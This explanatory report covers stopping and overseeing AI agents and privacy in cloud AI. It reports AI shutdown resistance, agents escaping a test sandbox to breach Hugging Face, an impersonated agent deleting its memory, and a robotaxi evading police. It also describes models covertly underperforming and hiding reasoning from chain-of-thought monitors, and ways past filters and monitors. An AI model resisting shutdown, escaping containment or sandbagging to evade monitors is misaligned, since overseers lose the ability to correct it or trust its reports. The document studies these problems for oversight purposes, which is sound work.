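Experiments have found that instructions alone do not reliably get a model to allow its own shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and the models often appeared to recognise that they were being tested. Nobody has measured how often models resist shutdown in real use. In one benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, which Perez cites, resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent kinds of misbehaviour, but the rate of roughly 16% is still far too high for anyone who needs to be able to stop a model reliably.

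In realistic settings, agents more commonly drift into violations through a series of sensible-looking steps. In another study Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps in advance. For a payment agent, that might give someone enough time to revoke the key.

An agent may also be unable to stop even after writing that it will. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to manipulate agents running on the messaging platform Discord. One agent, Ash, had published researchers' names without their consent. Under pressure from one of them, it agreed to leave the server and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It still replied whenever someone new addressed it, because it could not filter messages or halt its own processing. A mute function in the surrounding software would have stopped the replies.

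Controls outside the model can also fail, and then only the operator of the system the agent has reached may be able to stop it. According to Perez, this happened in the Hugging Face break-in: the isolation that OpenAI had assumed around agents under test failed, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

A website can block an agent more precisely if it can recognise the agent's traffic. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses for this purpose, while six used settings that make their traffic look like a person's Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed each web request cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where the request came from. Signing helps with agents whose developers want them to be recognised, but a site still needs its own defences against the rest.

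### When an agent obeys the wrong person

Ash also showed the opposite failure, in which an agent obeys a stop order from someone with no right to give it. A researcher playing an outsider asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the request to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the name changes, and refused again.

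The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages. According to *Agents of Chaos*, Ash followed instructions to shut down, reassign administrative access, and delete its files, including its memory.

Ash had no reliable authentication, or way to check that a command came from the person it appeared to come from. A display name proves almost nothing, because anyone can choose one. A password is better, and many systems also require a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone. With a cryptographic signature, the owner's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the message. The receiving software can check the code without knowing the key, and an impostor without the key cannot feasibly forge it.

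The software also has to check that the person is authorised to order this particular action. A designer at the furniture company could prove her identity and still have no right to close its bank access.

*Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, but notes that this remedy is specific to Discord. It would probably have helped Ash, but the model would still have to compare the sender's ID with the owner's, which Ash had done correctly in one channel but not in the next. Perez argues that authentication should operate independently of the agent, and that the agent should not be able to decide whether a valid command binds it. For the furniture company, the bank would verify the finance director's identity and revoke the key without the model needing to see the command.

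*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), whose lead authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argues that human oversight gives attackers a new target. The paper places a "privilege boundary" between an AI system and its overseers, because overseers have powers that ordinary users lack, such as shutting the system down. An attacker could gain those powers by impersonating an overseer, or prevent their use by blocking the overseer's messages. The paper also considers bribery, coercion and disgruntled employees. Authentication does little against these threats, because the people involved have valid credentials.

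Strict checks can also block someone who urgently needs to stop the system. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. An escalator's stop button works for anyone, and London's railway byelaws deter misuse with a fine. The furniture company could set its checks according to the damage a false command would do. It might let any employee pause payments for an hour but require a verified director to restart them, delete records or put someone else in charge. An impostor who could only pause Ash would have caused a nuisance, without the lasting damage that came from the deleted files and the transfer of control.

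### Stops in 1,213 reported incidents

Perez drew the incidents behind his figure of roughly 80% without a stop from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. He took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and set aside 80 to develop his classification rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each classified all of the other 1,400 without access to the other's answers, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

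In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study does not count this as a stop.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies and other private bodies made 76, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting systems off. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

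The study classified all 1,213 incidents as possible to stop in principle. In 340 of the 972 that were not stopped, somebody had a way to stop the incident but did not use it. In the other 632, nobody had a way to stop it, though one was possible. Perez divided these by whether legal authority or technical capacity was missing.

| | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing |
|---|---|---|
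| **Type of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **Type of system** | | |
| Not an agent | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 5 | 30 |

An AI system can go unstopped because no one has the authority to stop it or because the necessary technology is missing. American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, even though critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew and defendants challenged it in court. No institution had a procedure for suspending it. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and stopping in time would have required hazard detection that did not yet exist.

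The study provides little evidence about whether the technical means to stop software agents are usually missing. Its row for agents seems to contradict the idea that conventional software can always stop an agent from outside, but 23 of the 30 cases in which technology was missing involved self-driving cars and patrolling robots, which the study counts as agents. Only six involved software agents. A car has to detect a pedestrian and brake within moments, whereas someone often has time to revoke a payment agent's key.

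A stop occurred in 32% of incidents involving agents, compared with 18% of those involving systems with no agency. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. He found only two incidents in which a system resisted a stop or correction. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

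The finding that legal authority was usually missing is weaker than the total of 506 cases to 126 suggests. The coding rules automatically classed harms from deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Perez tested part of this choice by reversing 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement between the models. The legal share fell from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on where those cases went. But Claude cited the rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all of those counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall to about 28%. That would be an extreme reading, because platforms can remove a deepfake once they know about it, but Perez accepts that the result depends heavily on how he classified these harms.

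The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which they agreed and changed the coding in five, so two models can make the same mistake. The main figure still looks fairly robust to coding errors. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, about 83% had no stop. Where no other rule settled a disagreement, Perez chose the coding that weakened his own argument. The opposite choice would have raised the overall figure to about 86%.

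Selection is a bigger problem. The database collects things that went wrong, and if someone stops a system before it does harm, the press may never report it. The 80% is therefore a share of publicly reported incidents, and the share among all dangerous malfunctions could be considerably lower.

### What developers disclose about their agents

Before buying an agent, a customer may struggle to find out whether there is a usable way to stop it. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally published plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. The next edition, by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents, using information public by the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents,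 and there was no information about outside testing for 23.

Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four ran autonomously with no documented stop: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. These four may still have had one, since Staufer and colleagues relied mainly on documents and did not test how the agents behaved. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. A customer comparing products from the same documents would have to ask the vendor whether a stop exists, or might not find out until one is needed in an emergency.

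Monitoring also varies between agents. Ten provided detailed records of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. If the furniture company used one of those 12, it might first learn about the duplicate payments from its bank statement.

Even a documented stop may be too broad. On some business platforms, customers can stop an agent only by stopping every agent or withdrawing the whole deployment. To stop its payment agent, the furniture company might also have to stop the agents that answer customers and schedule deliveries. A manager might reasonably hesitate to do that over one duplicate payment, and the payment agent would keep paying invoices in the meantime.

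## Reading a model's written reasoning

A record of the furniture company's payments would show that its agent paid one supplier twice, but probably not why. The explanation may be in the agent's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer or act. A person can read this text, and so can a monitor, a program that looks for signs of misbehaviour. Chains of thought have sometimes been very explicit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) quotes the line "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that caught this line before the request reached the bank could hold the payment.

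### Why hard problems leave a written trace

Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes the results from the layer below. A result near the top of the stack can return to the bottom for more processing only through a token that the model writes, which then enters the stack as new input.

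Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The model cannot finish in a single pass, so it has to write down intermediate results at least nine times and continue from them. Real layers don't divide work this neatly, but the number of dependent steps they can do in one pass is still limited. Korbak and colleagues compare the written text to working memory. They argue that the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's servers, probably take long planning, so part of the plan should appear in the text.

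Written reasoning resembles an architectural guarantee of inspection because the model needs the text. However, the design guarantees only that information passes through the text, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable because models trained on vast amounts of human writing tend to use words as people do, but further training can change that tendency.

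The argument also doesn't cover easy tasks. A model may write out its reasoning on those, but it doesn't have to, so a clean transcript is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Even on a hard task, the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

Monitoring can work well despite these gaps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model read another's reasoning during programming tasks. This could catch attempts to cheat the scoring far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone, even though the monitoring model was the weaker one.

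OpenAI now combines this kind of reading with other checks. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, has other models review its reasoning and tool use, and alerts people who can intervene. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through it, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what it was looking for in the replay, but in September the system also flagged, within 15 minutes, a live incident in which a model in training reached the internet.

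### Promises about training

Reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Automated graders score the model's work, and training adjusts the weights to produce more of whatever scored well. If a grader has access to the reasoning and penalizes a plan to cheat, training may remove the plan from the text without stopping the cheating. OpenAI's stated practice is therefore to keep the reasoning away from the graders. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process" since its first reasoning models.

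A developer can break this promise by accident. CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reposts a May 2026 announcement from OpenAI that graders had seen the reasoning during some training, including for models it had already released. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. That is reassuring about the damage, but customers could hardly have discovered the fault by using the product, and learned of it because OpenAI found it and chose to publish.

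Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues note that largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. A penalty for long reasoning could teach a model to skip steps that a monitor needs. Pachocki adds that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself unsupervised.

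### Reasoning in internal states

The limit on unwritten reasoning also depends on developers continuing to build models that have it. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes an alternative called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer, which sends results through the same block of layers several times before the model writes each token. If the 100-layer model ran half its layers ten times, it could do 550 steps per token. The intermediate results are lists of numbers that people cannot read, which researchers nickname "neuralese". If a model did all its reasoning this way, a monitor could read only its answers and actions.

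Developers have a strong reason to want looped transformers. According to Kahn, studies have found that these models can match ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power.

In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI replied that it had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Astra still writes out its reasoning, and several of the critics Kahn cites were more worried about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might".

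According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, three employees whom OpenAI fired around the start of October had been raising concerns that the company might be giving its models a new capacity to conceal their thinking. All three co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The transformer's limit constrains only the model, and a company that wants to relax it may face no resistance except from its own staff.

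### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for Astra (3 September 2026) stated that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated, from what the monitor can see.

The main tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell whether this affected the answer. A process test uses a problem with few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to judge, for example, whether a piece of code cheats, and researchers compare its verdict with an independent check.

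The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor could read only the reasoning. Astra tended to write less, and it often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it persisted in two of the test environments. Scores also generally fell when the monitor could see both the reasoning and the actions. They rose when it could see only the actions, but OpenAI attributes part of that rise to flaws in the tests.

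Other tests measure whether a model could hide its reasoning if it tried. OpenAI gives models exam questions with an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it either. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested the same property. It also gave Astra competition mathematics problems without allowing written reasoning, and estimated how long the problems that Astra solved half the time would take a human. OpenAI also told models to get questions about dangerous subjects wrong on purpose and to hide that they were doing so.

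| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about the reasoning (OpenAI; reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about the reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of mathematics problem solved half the time with no written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor that read only the reasoning | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

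The mathematics result may be inflated, since the institute could not rule out that some of the problems were in Astra's training data. The last row is probably the most troubling, because developers use tests of dangerous knowledge to decide which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI concludes that if Astra covertly underperformed, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". However, the models were following instructions, so the result shows what Astra can do, not what it tends to do.

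One test supports the original argument about transformers. OpenAI asked both models to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while doing a programming job, and chose problems that Astra could not solve without writing out its reasoning. Neither model did so undetected. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, disagrees, arguing that a model that knows its reasoning will be read could write out only the innocent parts of a harmful task.

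Reading the reasoning and the actions together still worked much better. In a test where OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a reconstruction of the company's systems, a sensitive monitor with access to both caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's everyday monitoring did less well and sometimes rated Astra's sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

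OpenAI released Astra despite these results because its other tests showed a better-behaved model. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour comes from reading Astra's reasoning, which has become a less reliable source. The improvement may well be real, since many serious violations would show in Astra's actions anyway, but a fall in flags is harder to interpret when the monitor has less to read.

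### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI's earlier findings had been more hopeful. In December 2025, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to meaningfully harm monitorability. The following March, the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Astra made both papers out of date within a year.

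OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's increased control over its reasoning did not come from any significant grading of that reasoning, and "quite confident" that it did not come from changes in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that greater capability alone explains the decline, since the decline was much steeper than the earlier trend and nobody seems to have predicted it.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study OpenAI published on 10 November, found that better initial training on text and some changes in architecture help models reason without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over the reasoning they do write. Architecture therefore matters in general, even if it did not cause Astra's increased control. Both abilities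 are indirect measures of whether a model can evade monitors, and Inc. Russia reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at it. The researchers still expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

### Who can read the reasoning

The developer can read everything its model writes, but customers usually cannot. ChatGPT shows users a summary of the model's reasoning. Pachocki says this is mainly to protect the raw text from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the text. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, an informal transcript, records OpenAI's explanation that fully visible reasoning would become part of the product and so would be very hard to leave unsupervised.

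The argument for hiding a model's raw reasoning is sound but limited. If customers could read rude or legally awkward thoughts, they would complain, and the vendor would be tempted to train the model not to write them. For much the same reason, Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing the raw reasoning to users. But hiding it leaves the furniture company with a summary written by the vendor's software. If the summary is "checked the invoice and paid it", the company cannot tell whether an instruction from a website appeared in the raw reasoning. A customer that runs an open-weights model on its own machines doesn't have this problem, because the raw reasoning stays on those machines.

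Outside testers can see more of a model's reasoning, on terms the developer sets. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model. The AI Security Institute analysed Astra's raw reasoning but intends to rely on summaries for some of its monitoring. During its tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, which would presumably include its raw reasoning, but the Commission would have to know to ask for it.

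### Reporting and requiring readability

Korbak and colleagues want developers to test monitorability, publish the results with each model and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. If the reasoning became less readable during training, for instance, a developer might release an earlier version of the model. OpenAI has published much of its test suite so that other companies can report comparable scores, and has added results to its documents for older models. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a method that needs fewer resources and uses any capable language model to judge whether the reasoning is legible and covers the steps behind the answer.

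Published scores inform outsiders but don't oblige a developer to act on a bad one. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes making readability part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The developer would show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without written reasoning, and that monitors can detect any dangerous capabilities that the reasoning enables. Astra's mathematics result suggests that the first claim could fail for the next model. Kokotajlo has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard with technical specifications. Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars" for continued development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

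A requirement could also tie model design to a method that may not last. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to preserve the reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety techniques. For example, grading the reasoning might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify some loss of readability. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run. If only one company accepted this "monitorability tax", it would be at a disadvantage, which is an argument for imposing it on every company.

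False confidence is harder to guard against. Regulators might take readable reasoning as proof of safety even when the harmful part was never written down. A mandatory score would also give developers a reason to train models to produce reassuring text, a pressure that OpenAI's rule on graders is meant to prevent. The score may not be robust either, since in one test Astra's reasoning revealed less cheating when OpenAI told the model to be less monitorable.

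A rule could avoid some of these problems by specifying what a developer must be able to detect and leaving the method open. OpenAI is investigating both monitors that read a model's internal activity and ways to train models to confess to misbehaviour, but neither has yet replaced reading the reasoning. It promises not to let monitoring degrade further "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not specify the limit.

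## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and software that outsiders can check

People who use an AI model over the internet usually have to take the vendor's word for what its servers run and what data they keep. Apple has tried to make both checkable. Its Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop, such as summarising a long email. Before the device sends a request, it checks which software the server is running.

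A messaging service can deliver encrypted messages without being able to read them, but an AI model has to process the text, so its server needs a readable copy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the service, describes how such copies can leak. A company may promise not to log prompts, but a software update can accidentally start logging them, and outsiders have no way to notice. An administrator repairing a server during an outage may copy live data, and a criminal with the administrator's password can do so on purpose.

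### Five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the service:

- **Stateless computation:** the servers use personal data only to answer the request, nobody but the user can see it, and nothing remains afterwards.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the protections work by technical means and do not depend on outside components whose behaviour Apple cannot constrain.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's own staff have no way round the protections, even in an emergency.
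- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot go after one person's data without a broad attack on the whole system, which somebody would probably notice.
- **Verifiable transparency:** researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the live servers run the same software.

Apple removed the tools its staff could have used to read customers' prompts, instead of relying on a rule against reading them. Its servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and only types of records specified in advance can leave them. At a conference in June 2026, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, ranked cloud AI services on a scale from 0 to 3. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), level 0 covers services that rely largely on policies, and level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware. Apple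 wrote the scale, and the top level looks a lot like its own design.

### One request, step by step

The system relies on three tools. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A transparency log is a public list that its keeper can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry without being detected.

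Suppose a woman asks her phone to summarise a long email from her doctor.

1. Before releasing the server software, Apple computes hashes of all its code and publishes them in the log.
2. When a server starts, its security chip allows only code that Apple has signed to run. The server then produces an attestation, a signed statement of the hashes of its software, tied to an encryption key that cannot leave the chip.
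3. The phone asks for a server through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. It includes a single-use token showing that the device may use the service without showing whose it is. Apple's load balancer offers a selection of servers without knowing who is asking.
4. The phone compares each server's attestation with the log. If they match, it encrypts the email so that only those servers can open it. If they don't, it refuses to send the email.
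5. A server decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Whenever the server restarts, it also discards the key to its storage, so that anything left there becomes unreadable.

Because the phone refuses to send data to software that isn't in the log, this is an architectural guarantee against a careless engineer or a thief with stolen credentials. It is weaker against Apple as a company. Apple could sign a version that copies emails and add its hash to the log, and phones would accept it. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new hash, so people may send data to a version that no outsider has yet examined. Because of the log, Apple could not later deny having run that version. This is a strong deterrent for a company that sells privacy, but outsiders may discover a harmful version only after it has received people's data.

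### What researchers can examine, and what they found

Outsiders can download the software of every release and run it on a Mac in a "virtual research environment", which imitates one of the servers. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also offers the source code of certain security components under a restricted licence, and rewards people who find flaws. The top reward is $1 million, for taking control of a server remotely. Getting a server to run code that its attestation doesn't cover earns up to $100,000.

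Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) published the first outside study of the software on the user's side, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They reverse-engineered the relevant software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that the programs follow Apple's published protocol, with some deviations. Most of these concerned the tokens. Each device holds a long-lived token, which it exchanges for batches of single-use ones. In the study, a "single-use" token worked between two and five times. Tokens taken from a different Mac also worked, although according to Apple's documentation the server checks whether the two kinds of token belong together. The servers even accepted a long-lived token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros.

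None of this gave the researchers access to anyone else's requests, and they still needed a valid single-use token each time. The signature check is in the source code that Apple publishes, but the live service apparently doesn't perform it, so someone who had only read the source would have wrongly concluded that it did. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks.

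Dittmar and colleagues also found that the device decides whether a request goes to the cloud and doesn't tell the user at the time. Users could look up afterwards which server software had handled a request, but no setting let them keep all Apple Intelligence processing on the device.

### What still rests on trust

Apple designed the original server chips, signs the server software, publishes the log and writes the phone software that checks the servers against it. An update to the phone could remove that check, which would make the protections on the servers much less useful. Researchers might notice such an update, but perhaps not if only a few phones received it.

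An attestation can prove that a server runs a particular program, but researchers still have to work out what the program does. This would be easier if Apple offered reproducible builds, which let anyone compile published source code and get exactly the program that the company distributes. Apple doesn't, and it publishes only part of the source, so researchers have to work mostly from compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

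Outside researchers cannot inspect the hardware. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and several teams check it again on arrival while an observer from outside the company watches. The server gets the certificate that phones check for only after these steps. These are sensible precautions against someone planting a chip on the way from the factory, but they rely on people following procedures. A phone can check the certificate but not whether the people who issued it looked closely at the images. Apple pays for an independent audit of this process and publishes a new report every quarter.

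Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security firm, pointed out that Apple's promise to keep no user data can hold if the servers only run models. If they also trained models on users' requests, the system would retain some data from those requests.

### The move to Google's data centres

For two years the service ran only on Apple's own chips. Shrivastava's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* recounts that Apple and Google agreed in January 2026 to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini technology. On 8 June Apple announced that the most demanding requests, including those where the model uses tools, would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

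Google now has physical custody of some of the machines, but Apple's requirements did not change. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these machines use confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. Intel and NVIDIA supply the processors that do this, and Google supplies a security chip. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet. Apple alone approves the software, so phones would not use a version that Google substituted.

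The new arrangement requires users to trust more companies, but it makes attestations harder to fake. For any component that could leak data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, so one manufacturer's dishonesty or carelessness would not be enough to fake an attestation. On the original servers, only Apple's chip attested to what Apple's software was doing.

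Not all the protections were in place at the start. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that Apple would add them gradually during beta testing, and the announcement did not specify which ones were missing. In July, InfoQ (2026) still described the rollout as a preview. Apple's own servers were running alongside it, and an updated security guide was due later in the year. Users whose requests went to Google in those months had some of the technical protections and had to rely on Apple's promise to add the rest.

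The meaning of "stateless" may also be loosening. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, lists the contents of a revised security guide, which include an agent that holds a conversation and uses tools "with bounded cross-request state", meaning that it carries some information from one request to the next. An assistant needs some memory to hold a conversation, but a server that keeps a conversation for an hour has more data that could be exposed than one that deletes each request after answering it.

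### Comparable services from Meta and Google

Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages, closely resembles Apple's design. Meta requires that any attempt to weaken the system's confidentiality either make the system stop working or become publicly discoverable (Meta, 2025). Before sending anything, WhatsApp checks the server's attestation against a log. The internet company Cloudflare keeps this log, which is an advantage over having the vendor keep it. According to PPC Land, Meta built a private chat feature, Incognito Chat, on the same system in 2026.

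Outside auditors at Trail of Bits found serious problems in Meta's implementation of this. Outsiders could not rebuild the server software themselves, and the system did not verify the attestations of the NVIDIA chips running the model. The firm rated both flaws high-severity. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a subtler flaw. Researchers had already shown how to extract secret keys from AMD processors with outdated firmware, the software built into the chip. Compromised firmware could have misreported its version, so WhatsApp might have accepted a vulnerable server as up to date and sent it messages. Meta fixed this by checking the version against a certificate that AMD signs.

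NCC Group (2025), another security firm, found no way around the limits on what Meta's system may do with messages. But it noted that the guarantees rest mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies with "imperfect track records", and that full transparency would require Meta to open and attest every file.

Google let outsiders check less when it launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. It relied on an auditor's approval of the design and left deeper independent verification to a later stage. The auditor was again NCC Group, and ten of its consultants spent 100 working days on the review. They found three problems with attestation and a way to identify users under certain conditions from the timing of their traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google considered the timing risk low because it would be hard to pick one person out of so many simultaneous users. An audit examines the system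 only on certain dates, while Apple's and Meta's apps check the server each time they connect.

### Code and behaviour

Attestation answers a narrow question, and people who hear that a service is "verifiable" may assume that it answers others.

| What somebody wants to know | What attestation contributes | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the server running the published software? | The answer, if the hardware is sound | Nothing more |
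| Does that software keep prompts? | Certainty about which program to examine | Someone to examine it |
| Has the vendor replaced the model since last week? | The answer, if the hashes cover the weights | Nothing more |
| Does the model treat job applicants fairly? | Nothing | Tests of the model |
| Is somebody using the model to plan a crime? | Nothing | A look at the requests |

A model with a hidden flaw has a hash like any other, so a server running it would pass every check. If Anthropic had delivered a poisoned version of Claude, as the Pentagon worried it might, attestation would only have confirmed that the poisoned version was running. Apple states on its audit page that the auditor gives no assurance of any kind about the AI itself.

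Apple's service has no public interface for arbitrary questions, so Dittmar and colleagues tested its model by switching off security features on their own Macs, writing a chat program and collecting tokens from devices in their laboratory. They gave the model pairs of identical CVs under names associated with different ethnic groups. It declined to choose between them, and when forced to, it always picked the first one listed, which is arbitrary but not racially biased. On a standard exam for language models, it scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported when the researchers used the method from Apple's 2024 tests. When they let it reason step by step, it scored about as well as Apple had reported. They couldn't tell whether the difference came from their setup or from a different model. The research environment would not have resolved this, since it comes with demonstration models.

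### Privacy and misuse

A vendor can't investigate prompts it is unable to read. OpenAI's claim that it can detect breaches of its Pentagon contract depends on running classifiers and seeing their results. Apple has deliberately given up that visibility, so its staff couldn't find out what someone was doing with the model even if they had good reason to suspect a crime.

Apple can exert some control without reading any requests by limiting how many a device can make. The researchers found that a token stopped working for the day after about 1,000 requests. In one case, 400 consecutive requests in a day led to a block of one to two months. But they could obtain six long-lived tokens from a single device before hitting a limit, and an abuser could presumably do the same.

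A filter can also run inside the protected server. Meta's system has a separate content-filtering model, according to CyberInsider, and Apple's model has filters too. These can refuse a request without any employee seeing it. However, the company can't review what the filters let through, so it may not learn that people have found a way past them. Filters are also poor at recognising a plan spread over many requests. Ten questions about laboratory technique, asked over two weeks, may each look innocent, and the design prevents anyone from connecting them.

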